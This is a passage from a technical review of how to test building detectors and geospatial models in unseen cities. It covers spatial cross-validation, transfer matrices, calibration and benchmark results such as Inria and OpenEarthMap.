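Holding out countries or continents extends the same idea. Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation*, using models that estimate how much plant material a place contains. For each of three target regions, such as Africa, they trained one model on that region alone, one on all the other regions, and one on all regions together. The first model shows how difficult the region is with local labels, and the second shows how well a model can do without them. The dataset's only African countries are Ghana and Tanzania, so a good result for Africa covers only those two countries.

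Geographic distance is also only a rough guide to how severe a test is, because a Spanish colonial town in Mexico may look more like Seville than Hamburg does.

### When a spatial split is too harsh

Ecologists usually test their models by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, hold out each fold in turn, train on the rest and average the scores. Because they often make maps from scattered field measurements, they have argued for years about whether the folds should be random or spatial, with training and test data drawn from separate areas.

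Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, argue for holding out whole blocks. They imagine a lizard that spread gradually along a chain of islands from one starting point. Climate varies along the chain, so a model could use it to predict where the lizard lives even if climate had no effect on the species. Random folds would make this model look accurate, because the training data would include lizards from near every test site.

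*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that estimated the biomass of one-kilometre squares of central African forest from satellite, climate and terrain data. The model explained 53% of the variation with random folds, but only 14% with spatial folds. When the researchers removed training squares within 100 kilometres of a test square, it explained almost nothing. A model that used only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The researchers concluded that the full model was mostly using its data to locate each square roughly, then predicting a biomass similar to that of nearby training squares. A building detector could use soil colour or street patterns in the same way.

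In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reply that spatial folds can make a map look much worse than it is. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any new map of the area. They then drew 500 sample points, trained a model on them, and estimated its error with each kind of fold, repeating this 500 times. When the points were spread across the area, random folds gave nearly the right error, while spatial folds overestimated it. When the points were clustered, random folds underestimated the error, but the spatial methods overestimated it by more. The researchers recommend choosing test sites at random from the whole area to be mapped, because the estimate is then unbiased, however similar neighbouring sites are.

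The two sides disagree less than the title of the reply suggests. Roberts and colleagues had already warned that blocks can force a model to extrapolate and so exaggerate its errors, and Wadoux and colleagues accept that random folds mislead when the data are clustered. They still disagree, mostly about what the score is for. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) distinguishes between evaluating a model and evaluating the accuracy of one map, but Wadoux and colleagues object that nobody has explained what validating a model means if not validating its map. The difference is fairly clear for a building detector, because people train it in one place and use it in others.

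The city of 50 estates shows how the choice of held-out places depends on the aim. Suppose its planning office has labelled 800 tiles scattered at random and wants to map the other 200. The list of roof colours will map them almost perfectly, as the random split predicts, and the score of zero from held-out estates would be far too low. If the office wants to map the next city, where the roofs have other colours, the score of zero is the better forecast.

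Many real cases fall in between. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, therefore recommend choosing folds so that the test points are as far from the training points as the places to be mapped are. They repeated the Amazon experiment and added a case in which the area to be mapped lay entirely outside the training region. In that case, even spatial folds and their own matched folds underestimated the error. If labels come from only one city, holding out blocks of that city, however far apart, may likewise underestimate the errors in another.

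Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose reporting where a model's score applies. They call this its "area of applicability", the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. To find it, they measure how much the model's inputs at each new place differ from its training data, and exclude places where the difference exceeds a threshold. They base the threshold on how much the test data differed from the training data during cross-validation. Spatial folds usually give a lower score than random folds, but one that applies to a larger area.

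The method is harder to apply to building detectors. Rainfall and altitude are numbers that a program can compare directly, but comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor test of whether they show similar buildings. A researcher could instead compare the features that a network computes from the images. Using the detector's own features would be risky, because a detector that marks Lake Zurich as building may represent water and roofs similarly, and the lake would then count as familiar. Features from a separate network would be safer, but that network could miss other differences.

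### Less visible leaks

Even when the training and test cities are far apart, using the test city to choose a model can inflate the model's score there. Researchers usually save many versions of a detector during training and keep the best one. Suppose 20 versions would all average an IoU of 0.50 over many new cities, but their scores in any one city vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the researcher keeps the version that scores highest in the test city, its score there will be about 0.56, but it will still average 0.50 in other new cities. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn of the same problem when researchers use cross-validation both to choose a model and to report its accuracy. Choosing the detection threshold with the test city's labels can also inflate the score, but by less.

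Maggiori and colleagues took their validation tiles from the training cities. This may favour the version of the detector that performs best in those cities, and versions that perform equally well there can differ a lot elsewhere. Beery and colleagues instead used their one spare unseen location for validation. When they repeated the experiment with two other locations in that role, the results hardly changed.

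A held-out city can also share its imagery with a training city. Two neighbouring towns, for example, may appear in a single satellite image, with the same haze and shadows. The Inria benchmark, which separates training from test cities, has West Tyrol in its training set and East Tyrol and Innsbruck, Tyrol's capital, in its test set. Maggiori and colleagues point out that the West and East Tyrol images come from different flights and differ in illumination. But the images and building records for all three places come from Tyrol's authorities, so performance there is weak evidence of how a detector would handle a different image provider or different labelling rules.

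Leaks through pretrained encoders are the hardest to check for. One model that Sialelli and colleagues tested uses AlphaEarth Foundations, a pretrained system that summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre pixel. Its pretraining included reconstructing measurements from GEDI, an orbiting laser instrument that also supplied the study's biomass labels. The researchers therefore removed every validation and test sample that coincided with a pretraining location. This was possible only because a list of those locations was public.

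An encoder pretrained on unlabelled images of the target city is a milder case, because its training did not include the locations of the buildings. But a test there no longer shows how well the detector works in a city whose images are entirely new to it. Anyone testing a detector built on DINOv3, such as Huang and colleagues' detector, would need to know which places the pretraining images show. The Yangtze Delta researchers avoided this problem by training their network from scratch, since no pretrained encoder existed for their 15 input channels.

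### Which cities, and how many

Good test cities differ from the source city in a known way. Buffalo differed from Massachusetts in its streets, its image provider and the conditions on the day of the flight, all at once, although the labels for both came from OpenStreetMap. A few rules make the results easier to interpret:

- To test the effect of the buildings, choose cities with different roofs that the same camera photographed in the same season, at the same resolution, and that the same team labelled.
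- To test the effect of the imagery, stay in the source city and change only the camera or the date.
- Match the share of ground that buildings cover, or include it as a separate factor, because density alone can change the score.
- Use several cities for each factor. Cities with different roofs also tend to have different trees and street widths, and one pair can't show which of these caused a loss.
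- Fix the list of cities before looking at any scores.

The best way to estimate how well the detector works in cities generally is to choose the held-out cities at random, as Wadoux and colleagues recommend for map locations. In practice, researchers use the cities for which labels exist. Maggiori and colleagues considered only places with free recent images and free official building records, and rejected Seattle and Spokane because the records didn't line up with the images. Cities with good records may well be easier to map than cities without them, which most need a detector.

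The number of cities matters much more than the number of tiles. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the average score between cities, and σ_t the standard deviation of the scores of tiles within a city. With *m* randomly chosen cities and *n* tiles from each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_c² / *m* + σ_t² / (*mn*)).

Suppose σ_c is 0.10 and σ_t is 0.20. The standard error is 0.10 with 1,000 tiles from one city, and still 0.10 with 10,000. With 100 tiles from each of ten cities, it falls to 0.03. For learning about cities in general, 1,000 tiles from one city are about as informative as five tiles, each from a different city. The formula also overstates how informative large samples from one city are, because it treats the tiles within a city as independent, whereas neighbouring tiles partly repeat each other. Ploton and colleagues call such observations "pseudoreplicates".

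Published margins of error often leave out the variation between cities. The IoU in *ACBDT* has a margin of ±0.003, which comes from training the detector three times and testing it on the same tiles, so it reflects random variation between training runs. Chowdhury and colleagues call their method of screening detected outlines for mistakes "highly transferable" after it correctly judged 95% of the outlines at one new site, which is in the same division of Bangladesh as the training sites.

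The number of source cities also matters. A researcher who trains a detector in Vienna and tests it in 20 other cities learns a good deal about that detector, but has only one example of what a detector learns from a single city. A detector trained in Chicago might learn something different.

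## Measuring how much performance is lost in a new region

The simplest measure of how badly a detector transfers is its score in the source city minus its score in the target city. A large drop may mean that the detector learned only local cues, or just that the target city is harder. If the target city's buildings are small, crowded and half hidden by trees, even a detector trained there would do poorly.

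Some regions can be much harder than others, even for a network that has trained on images from them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *GBSS*, assembled 116,900 image tiles from six continents, showing about 742,000 buildings, and tested one network design on the tiles from each continent. Its IoU was 80% in North America and in Australia, 76% in Europe, 62% in South America, 61% in Asia and 57% in Africa. The 23-point gap between North America and Africa doesn't show a failure to generalise, because no continent was held out. Hu and colleagues don't state whether they trained a single network on all the continents or a separate one on each, but either way the network tested on African tiles had also trained on African tiles.

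They attribute the low scores to cluttered surroundings in Africa, high-rise buildings in Asia and a shortage of samples in South America. These explanations are plausible but untested, and Africa may also have had few training tiles, since most of the samples come from Europe, North America and Asia. If a detector trained only in North America also scored 57% in Africa, it would match a network trained with African labels, so its 23-point drop would not be evidence that it had learned features specific to North America.

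*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, gives the example of a network trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow more densely, so a network could score lower in one region than another even if it had trained on both. To isolate the effect of training in a different region, researchers have to keep the test images fixed and change the training images.

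### A transfer matrix

A transfer matrix measures this loss for several cities at once. Each row is a training city and each column is a test city. The IoU scores here are invented.

| Trained in | Tested in A | Tested in B | Tested in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The detector from A drops by 0.50 when it moves to C. But a detector trained in C, with labels from C, reaches only 0.50 there. Let S(X, Y) be the score of a detector trained in X and tested in Y. The drop then splits into two parts:

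S(A, A) − S(A, C) = [S(A, A) − S(C, C)] + [S(C, C) − S(A, C)]

0.50 = 0.30 + 0.20

Of the 0.50 drop from A to C, 0.30 is added difficulty and 0.20 is transfer loss, which training in C would have avoided. Of the 0.20 drop from A to B, 0.05 is added difficulty and 0.15 is transfer loss. The total drop is two and a half times as large in C as in B, but the transfer losses are similar.

Comparing scores only along a row can also hide a loss. The detector trained in C scores higher in A and B than in C, so the row shows no drop. But it still scores 0.24 lower in A than the detector trained there.

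Researchers used this comparison for text before they used it for buildings. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012), following earlier work by Glorot and colleagues, tested programs that judge whether a product review is favourable. For example, a program might train on book reviews and then judge reviews of kitchen appliances. The paper defines transfer loss as that program's error rate minus the error rate of a program trained on kitchen reviews. For several pairs of products the loss was negative, meaning that the program trained on a different product did better. However, that program used features learned from reviews of many products, while the program it was compared with used plain word counts, so better features may explain some of its advantage. To avoid this problem with building detectors, it is best to use the same design in every cell of the matrix.

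### The generalisation score and its weak point

Differences are hard to average over cities of very different difficulty, so some researchers use ratios. Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, proposed a generalisation score G for a detector trained on X. It is an average over N target sets Y:

G = (1/N) Σ F1(train X, test Y) / F1(train Y, test Y)

Their target sets were groups of camera angles over Atlanta, but the formula works equally well for cities. Using the IoU scores in the matrix, the detector from A gets

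(0.60/0.75 + 0.30/0.50) / 2 = (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70.

The detectors from B and C get 0.80 and 0.75. On average, then, A's detector achieves 70% of what a local detector would.

The result depends on the measure used in the ratio. Converting the same IoU scores to F1 raises A's result from 0.70 to 0.78. Dividing errors instead of scores, as the 2012 paper on reviews does, can even reverse the order of the cities. If 1 − IoU is the error, A's detector makes 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 times the local error in B and 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 times in C, so it transfers worse to B, although it transfers worse to C by the ratio of scores. It helps if researchers publish the whole matrix along with any summary.

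A more serious weakness is that G can be high because the reference score is low. A detector that scored 0.10 in every city, whichever city it trained in, would have a perfect G of 1. Something similar may have happened in Atlanta, where Mask R-CNN, a general-purpose network, had a G of 0.78 and TernausNet, designed for overhead images, had 0.42. But when both trained on all the angles, Mask R-CNN's average F1 was only 0.29, against 0.43 for TernausNet. Weir and colleagues suggest that the specialised networks overfitted to particular angles. That may be right, but Mask R-CNN's lower reference score could also help explain its higher G.

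The reference can also be poor because the target city has few labels. Suppose C has only 50 labelled tiles, and a detector trained on them scores 0.35 instead of 0.50. The transfer loss from A to C then shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, and A's G rises from 0.70 to 0.83. The choice of reference can matter in practice, as it does for Mnih's road detector, which fell from 0.887 in Massachusetts to 0.561 in Buffalo, a drop of 0.326. A network that Mnih trained on a small area of Buffalo scored 0.796. With that network as the reference, 0.091 of the drop is added difficulty and 0.235 is transfer loss. If the reference is instead the Massachusetts network after further training on the same Buffalo labels, which scored 0.879, almost the whole drop is transfer loss.

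Ideally, the reference detector would train on as many labelled tiles from the target city as the transferred detector had from the source city. *WILDS* found this impractical for all ten of its datasets and often used a mixture instead, replacing some of the original training examples with examples from the target. The number of training examples stays about the same, and so does the test set. A model trained on a mixture may do slightly worse in the target city than one trained only on target examples, which would make the transfer loss look too small. But if it does well in both cities, a single model of that design can handle both, and the target isn't simply too hard for it.

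Even a good reference measures difficulty only for one design and one set of labels. If the footprints in C are often misplaced, every detector tested there will score lower, and this will appear in the matrix as difficulty. If the footprints in C follow different labelling rules from those in A, as in the example of the grain stores, a detector trained in C can learn those rules, and its resulting advantage over a detector trained in A will appear as transfer loss.

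Taking the reference score from another paper is risky. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers on networks pretrained for satellite and aerial images. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for what seemed to be the same model, benchmark and procedure. The median difference was 0.1 points, but the scores differed by at least 5 points in 47 cases and by at least 10 in 18. In one case, two papers reported IoUs of 30.1% and 62.2% for the same model on images of cashew plantations. Corley and colleagues suspect undisclosed differences in the data splits, the colour channels or the part of the network added on top of the pretrained encoder.

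Discrepancies of this size could hide the effect that a transfer matrix measures. For example, Doerksen and Kerner found in *EarthShift* that such models do around 20% worse outside their training conditions. Computing every cell of the matrix with the same code is therefore much safer.

### Sparsely built cities score lower

Part of the added difficulty can come purely from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are building, *r* the detector's recall, and *f* the share of background pixels that it wrongly marks as building. Then

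IoU = *rp* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In every row of this table, a hypothetical detector has a recall of 0.90 and wrongly marks 2% of the background.

| Share of ground covered by buildings | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The IoU falls from 0.83 to 0.45 because a sparsely built area has more background that the detector can mistake for buildings and fewer buildings to offset those errors. Real images differ in density by about this much, with buildings covering 9.5% of the training pixels in the Atlanta images and 1% to 2% of the Forez test tile.

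Reporting *r* and *f* separately for each city avoids the problem. A researcher can also put each city's *r* and *f* into the formula with the same *p*, such as 10%, to estimate the IoU if the cities were equally dense. This correction is only approximate, because *f* also depends on what the city contains. Many false pixels lie along the edges of real buildings, so there are fewer of them where buildings are sparse, while a city with many car parks may have more because the detector mistakes car parks for buildings.

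A difference in building density can add to the measured transfer loss as well as to the difficulty of the region. A detector trained in a sparse city learns that buildings are rare, so it marks fewer doubtful pixels as buildings. Suppose its recall is 0.80 and it wrongly marks 0.5% of the background. Where buildings cover 2% of the ground, its IoU is 0.64, compared with 0.45 for the detector above. The difference of 0.19 counts as transfer loss, although that detector finds more of the buildings and may only need a higher threshold.

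### Thresholds and calibration

Suppose the detector from A scores 0.30 in C at its usual threshold of 0.5, but would score 0.42 at the best threshold for C. If the detector trained in C is already at its own best threshold, 0.12 of the transfer loss of 0.20 comes from the threshold, and the other 0.08 would remain at any threshold. The score of 0.30 is what a user without any labels from C would get, while 0.42 shows how well the detector can separate buildings from everything else. To estimate the second score fairly, the researcher should choose the threshold on some of C's tiles and measure the score on others.

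If only the density has changed, the researcher can calculate the correction. In the earlier example of a detector that moved from an area with 2% building pixels to one with 30%, the odds that a pixel of any given appearance is building rise by a factor of

(0.30/0.70) / (0.02/0.98) = 21.

The detector therefore assigns odds of 1 to 21, a score of about 0.045, to a pixel that has an even chance of being building in the dense city. To mark the pixels that are more likely than not to be building, the threshold should fall from 0.5 to 0.045. If this recovers most of the loss, it supports the hypothesis that the detector has learned a general category and only its calibration is specific to the source city.

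The calculation assumes that the detector was well calibrated in the city where it was trained, meaning that its scores matched real frequencies. For example, about 90% of the pixels it scored at 0.9 were building. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averaging these gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more predictions. If a detector is on average 90% confident about the pixels in a bin but right about only 60% of them, that bin's gap is 0.30.

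A detector that is well calibrated in its training city may not remain so elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) added small trainable decoders to 15 pretrained encoders and tested them on five mapping tasks, including building footprints, before and after degrading the test images with motion blur or sensor noise. Under the strongest blur, the average calibration error rose to 4.75 times its original level for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and to 3.47 times for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under noise, the original ranking of the encoders by calibration soon became almost useless for predicting the new one, and the ranking by IoU was little better as a predictor.

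Common remedies for poor calibration didn't help much. In the same team's tests on classifying whole images, the errors were mostly overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on clean images, barely changed the calibration error of the satellite-pretrained encoders under moderately severe artificial cloud (0.400 without it, 0.403 with it). *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that averaging the outputs of several networks improved the labelling of degraded images but did not reliably correct the calibration.

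Blur and noise don't change the buildings themselves, so these experiments resemble a change of camera more than a change of city. A new city could affect calibration more or less than blur and noise did. The experiments do show that checking calibration on clean images from the source city isn't enough, and that anyone who wants to rely on a detector's confidence scores in C needs some labels from C.

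### Counting pixels or counting buildings

Whether a detector appears to lose performance in a new region can depend on whether it is scored by pixel or by building. For example, in a district with one warehouse of 10,000 pixels and 100 huts of 25 pixels each, a detector that outlines the warehouse perfectly and misses every hut has a pixel IoU of 0.80. If each building counts once, the detector has found one of 101 buildings, and its F1 score is 0.02.

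Building scores can be too strict for small buildings. If a detected outline is shifted two pixels sideways from the reference, a hut five pixels wide has an IoU of 0.43 and fails the usual threshold of 0.5, while a building 50 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.92 and passes. The same small misalignment between map and image could sharply lower the building score in a city of huts but have no effect in a city of apartment blocks.

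Terraces cause a different kind of disagreement between the pixel and object scores. If a detector marks ten adjoining houses of equal size as one object, every pixel is right, but the object has an IoU of only 0.1 with each house, so it matches none of them. A detector trained on detached houses may do this because it has learned what building material looks like from above but was not trained to find the boundary between adjoining roofs. Reporting both scores, with recall broken down by building size, makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

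### Worst cities, repeated runs and resampling

An average over cities can hide a complete failure in one of them. *WILDS* evaluates a land-use classifier by its accuracy in the worst of several world regions. This suits users who need a map of every region, but the worst score tends to fall as the number of cities rises. If city scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the worst of three cities will score about 0.52 on average, and the worst of 30 about 0.40. A low percentile, such as the tenth, is easier to compare between studies. The worst city may also just be the hardest one, so the city where the detector has the lowest score relative to a model trained there is more informative about what the detector has learned.

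Chance in training adds another source of error. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, evaluated 100 models with the same code. When they trained the mapping models three times with different random seeds, the IoU, averaged over classes, typically had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, though in a tenth of cases it was 1.2 or more. Those scores are from ordinary benchmarks, and the spread can be much larger under harder conditions, as it was for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers. For a classifier of abusive comments in *WILDS*, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst-served group.

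The transfer loss is the difference between two detectors' scores, so it contains the random variation of both. If the standard deviation between runs, when tested in C, is 0.02 for the detector trained in C and 0.04 for the detector trained in A, a loss calculated from one run of each has a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.04²), or about 0.045. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to 0.02.

Variation between cities is usually the largest source of uncertainty, and resampling is a simple way to estimate it. Suppose a researcher tests a detector in eight cities, divides each score by the local detector's score in that city, and gets these ratios: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. The average is 0.70. A program draws eight cities at random from the list, allowing repeats, and averages their ratios. After doing this thousands of times, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5%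 of the averages. The remaining range, about 0.56 to 0.84, is a 95% confidence interval for the average ratio.

Resampling tiles instead, with 500 from each city, would leave out the variation between cities and give an interval that is too narrow, roughly 0.69 to 0.71. With only two or three test cities, even resampling by city is unreliable, and listing the scores is better. If the matrix has many rows, the program can also resample the training cities to show how much the result depends on where the detector was trained.

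Two detectors' intervals can overlap even when one detector is better. Lehmann and colleagues compared the ten best classifiers in their evaluation, two at a time on each dataset, and found that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in 73% of the comparisons. They caution that this doesn't settle whether the differences are real, because the models were tested on the same images. The same caution applies to detectors tested on the same cities. Suppose a second detector's ratio is exactly 0.03 lower than the first's in each of the eight cities. The two intervals overlap almost completely, but an interval for the difference would exclude zero. To compare two detectors, the researcher should therefore subtract their scores city by city and resample the differences.

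## What tests in unseen cities and regions have found

Maggiori and colleagues, who also published the Zurich picture, released the Inria benchmark, a widely used test of detectors in unseen cities, in November 2016. At the time, researchers commonly trained and tested detectors on parts of the same image. The benchmark's training set covers Austin, Chicago, Kitsap County, Vienna and West Tyrol. Its test set covers San Francisco, Bellingham in Washington State, Bloomington in Indiana, Innsbruck and East Tyrol. Each place has 36 aerial images, which together cover 81 square kilometres with pixels 30 centimetres wide. Inria, the French research institute behind the benchmark, publishes building labels only for the training set, so researchers have to submit their maps to the official server to get a score on the test set.

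### Five familiar cities and five new ones

Maggiori and colleagues set aside the first five images of each training city and trained three convolutional networks on the rest. The basic network produced blurry maps. The other two recovered more detail by using features from several layers, and the best of them, the MLP network, learned how to combine those features.

| Network | IoU on reserved images of the training cities | IoU in the unseen cities | Difference in points |
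|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 53.82% | 42.19% | 11.63 |
| Skip | 62.97% | 55.82% | 7.15 |
| MLP | 64.67% | 59.31% | 5.36 |

In the unseen cities, the MLP network's IoU ranged from 50.40% in Bloomington to 62.51% in East Tyrol. Its overall score there was 5.36 points lower than on the reserved images, but the two scores come from different cities. On the reserved images, the same network scored 72.13% in Vienna and only 51.50% in Kitsap County, although it had trained on images from both. A gap of five points between two groups of cities could easily arise just because one group is harder. Separating that effect from transfer loss would require a network trained on labels from the test cities.

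The overall scores also give more weight to densely built cities, because they pool the pixels of all five. The published figures imply that about 37% of the pixels counted towards the IoU on the reserved images came from Vienna, and only 3% from Kitsap County. If every city counts equally, the MLP network averages 60.8% on the reserved images and 58.3% in the unseen cities, and the difference shrinks to 2.5 points.

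A later network, ICT-Net, even scored higher in the unseen cities than on the reserved images. *Semantic Segmentation from Remote Sensor Data and the Exploitation of Latent Learning* reports an IoU of 80.32% in the unseen cities, while *Contextual Pyramid Attention Network for Building Segmentation in Aerial Imagery* (2020) reports 75.50% on the reserved images. The two figures may not come from the same trained version, but they make it doubtful that the unseen cities are the harder test.

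Maggiori and colleagues called the generalisation of their benchmark networks "satisfactory" in the same paper that shows another detector marking Lake Zurich as building. The two results are compatible because the detector that failed in Zurich had trained on one semirural area, Forez, while the benchmark networks had trained on five places on two continents, under varied lighting. The benchmark's test cities also resemble its training cities more closely than Zurich resembles Forez. The researchers put dense and sparse places from both Europe and the United States in each set, and brought all the images to the same resolution. San Francisco, in the test set, roughly resembles Chicago, in the training set, and East Tyrol clearly resembles West Tyrol, but Forez may have contained nothing like the middle of Lake Zurich.

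Calling an IoU of 59% "satisfactory" is also generous, because a network with that score could still make mistakes as bad as the one in Zurich.

### Which later scores come from unseen cities

About a year after the release, the leading score in the unseen cities was 72.55%. *Large-scale semantic classification*, by Huang, Lu and colleagues, describes the four best entries. The winner, from Duke University, was a U-Net, a network that passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. It trained on the same five cities as the 2017 networks, with flipped and rotated copies of the images. Because the network predicted poorly near the edges of a tile, the team ran the trained version on much larger tiles. The 13-point improvement required no additional cities, so much of the MLP network's error in unseen cities must have come from its design and training.

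The Duke entry won because of its result in San Francisco, the city with the most weight in the pooled score. In Bellingham it scored lowest of the four entries. If every city had counted equally, the second-placed entry would have won by 71.9% to 71.0%. ICT-Net took the lead in February 2019 with 80.32%, more than 1.5 points ahead of the next entry.

Some papers cite higher figures, but these don't necessarily come from the unseen cities. *UAGLNet* (2025) compares its detector on Inria images with several other detectors, one of which has an IoU of 83.08%. The tiles come from the 180 labelled images, all of which show the five training cities. The 83.08% detector comes from *Building Extraction from Remote Sensing Images via an Uncertainty-Aware Network* (2023), which lists only those five cities in its description of the data. *RiFCN* (2018) also used the first five images of each training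 city as its test set.

These scores measure how well a detector maps the unlabelled parts of a familiar city, so 83.08% isn't an improvement on ICT-Net's 80.32%. The simplest way to tell whether a paper's score comes from unseen cities is to check whether its maps were submitted to the official server. *Accurate Polygonal Mapping of Buildings in Satellite Imagery* (2022) submitted its maps there, and would otherwise have had no labels for the unseen cities.

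Some newer datasets include a separate test set of places that aren't in the training data. WHU-Mix, one of the datasets used in *PolyBuild* (2026), combines several older collections and has two test sets. The second has 6,011 tiles and doesn't overlap geographically with the training set.

### A detector trained only in Christchurch

All the Inria networks were trained on several cities. Lavista Ferres writes in *Fast Building Segmentation From Satellite Imagery and Few Local Labels* that a detector trained in just one city should do worse, because a model from one location usually won't generalise well to places where the images look different.

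*The P3 Dataset* (2025) tests a detector trained on one city. The paper introduces P3, a collection of aerial images, laser scans and building outlines, and compares a model trained on it with one trained on the WHU aerial images, which cover 450 square kilometres of Christchurch, New Zealand (*ConInfer*, 2026). The IoU scores fill most of a transfer matrix.

| Trained on | Tested in Christchurch | Tested on P3 | Tested on Inria images |
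|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch | 94.1% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| P3 | 81.3% | 69.5% | 70.8% |

The Christchurch model's IoU falls by 28.8 points when it is tested on P3, mostly because P3 is harder rather than because the model learned only local cues. A model trained on P3 reaches only 69.5% there. By the method in the previous section, 24.6 points of the drop are added difficulty and 4.2 are transfer loss. The Christchurch model achieves 94% of the P3-trained model's score.

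In the other direction, the P3 model scores higher in Christchurch than on its own test images, but still 12.8 points below the model trained in Christchurch. The local model's advantage may come partly from cues that work only in Christchurch, such as its common roof types, and partly from the habits of the people who labelled its images, neither of which a model trained elsewhere could learn.

On the Inria images, the Christchurch model scored slightly higher than the MLP network's 64.67% in 2017, which came from reserved images of the cities that network was trained on. The two tests may not have used the same images, but a modern detector trained only on Christchurch seems to have done about as well in those cities as an older one trained on them.

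This would be hard to explain if the Christchurch model had learned only local cues, because a rule based on one city's roof colours would probably have failed on many of the P3 and Inria images. The mixture hypothesis and a general category with local calibration both fit better. The main weaknesses of the evidence are that a reference score of 69.5% is low enough to hide some transfer loss, and that Christchurch is only one source city. Both models also scored low on satellite images of Las Vegas, partly because the reference map there is missing some buildings.

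### From 73 regions to 24 others

In *OpenEarthMap*, Xia, Yokoya and colleagues labelled 5,000 aerial and satellite images from 97 regions in 44 countries, using eight land-cover classes, including buildings. For one test, they trained networks on 73 regions and tested them on the other 24. Both groups included regions from all six continents and a balance of urban and rural areas.

The researchers compared three versions of each network. The first was trained only on the 73 source regions. The second, the reference, was trained with labels from the target regions. The third used domain adaptation, which adjusts a network with unlabelled images of the target regions. These are the IoU scores for buildings.

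| Network | Source labels only | After domain adaptation | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2, an older design | 61.87% | 55.31% to 65.46%, depending on the method | 63.93% |
| SegFormer, a transformer | 75.79% | 77.30% | 79.81% |

SegFormer scored 4.0 points lower on buildings without labels from the target regions, and adaptation recovered 1.5 of those points. Buildings transferred better than most other classes. The loss was 7.1 points for roads and 14.8 for bare land.

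The choice of network mattered more than access to target labels. SegFormer without target labels scored almost 12 points higher than DeepLabV2 with them. Of the eight adaptation methods applied to DeepLabV2 without target labels, three lowered its building score and three others raised it above the score of DeepLabV2 with target labels. A model with target labels is therefore a useful comparison, but its score is not an upper limit.

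The reference score may be close to the highest these labels allow. Xia and colleagues had two different people label each of 200 images from the collection, then trained a network on the rest. For buildings, the IoU between the network's output and the human labels was less than 0.34 points below the IoU between the two people's labels. Some of the remaining error in any region may therefore come from disagreement between labellers about where a building ends.

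Training on one continent and testing on another was harder. Xia and colleagues describe larger differences in the content and style of the images, although they don't discuss buildings separately. The smallest gaps outside Oceania were from Europe to North America and from Asia to North America. The largest gap was from Africa to Europe for a U-Net and from North America to Africa for SegFormer. Adaptation improved on plain SegFormer in 20 of the 30 pairs of continents, but failed badly in two pairs with Oceania as the target.

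This test changes the amount of training data as well as the distance, because a network trained on one continent has far fewer images and regions to learn from than one trained on 73 regions worldwide. Oceania, which has the fewest images, was the worst continent to train on, and Xia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data.

One test of the value of varied training data used images of an area between Washington, DC, and Maryland. A U-Net trained on OpenEarthMap had a building IoU of 63.44%, while one trained on LoveDA, a dataset from three regions of China, had 45.85%. Both were tested on the same images, so the difference of almost 18 points can't come from a harder test. But OpenEarthMap also has more finely drawn labels than LoveDA and includes other images from the United States, which may explain part of the difference.

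### Small losses between Europe and North America

Sakeena, Stumpe and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness and Generalization Ability of Building Footprint Extraction*, found that detectors transferred well. Their images covered 16 European and eight North American cities, all with 30-centimetre pixels. They used two kinds of network: SegNet, which labels every pixel directly, and Mask R-CNN, which draws a box around each object and then outlines the object inside it.

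The researchers tested both networks on new images of the training cities and of unseen cities. They report that performance was mostly "a few percentage points" lower in the unseen cities. With all the training data, SegNet's IoU was between 0.61 and 0.65 on all four test sets. With a smaller training set it was between 0.52 and 0.56, so the amount of training data made more difference than whether the city was in the training data.

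For the test across continents, they trained each network on one continent and tested it on both. The scores are F1.

| Trained in | SegNet, tested in North America | SegNet, tested in Europe | Mask R-CNN, tested in North America | Mask R-CNN, tested in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Europe | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Mask R-CNN scored almost as well when trained on the other continent as when trained locally. SegNet scored 0.07 lower in Europe when trained on North American images instead of European ones, but in North America the version trained in Europe scored 0.09 higher than the local one. The European training set had more cities and about 60% more images, which may have outweighed the difference between continents.

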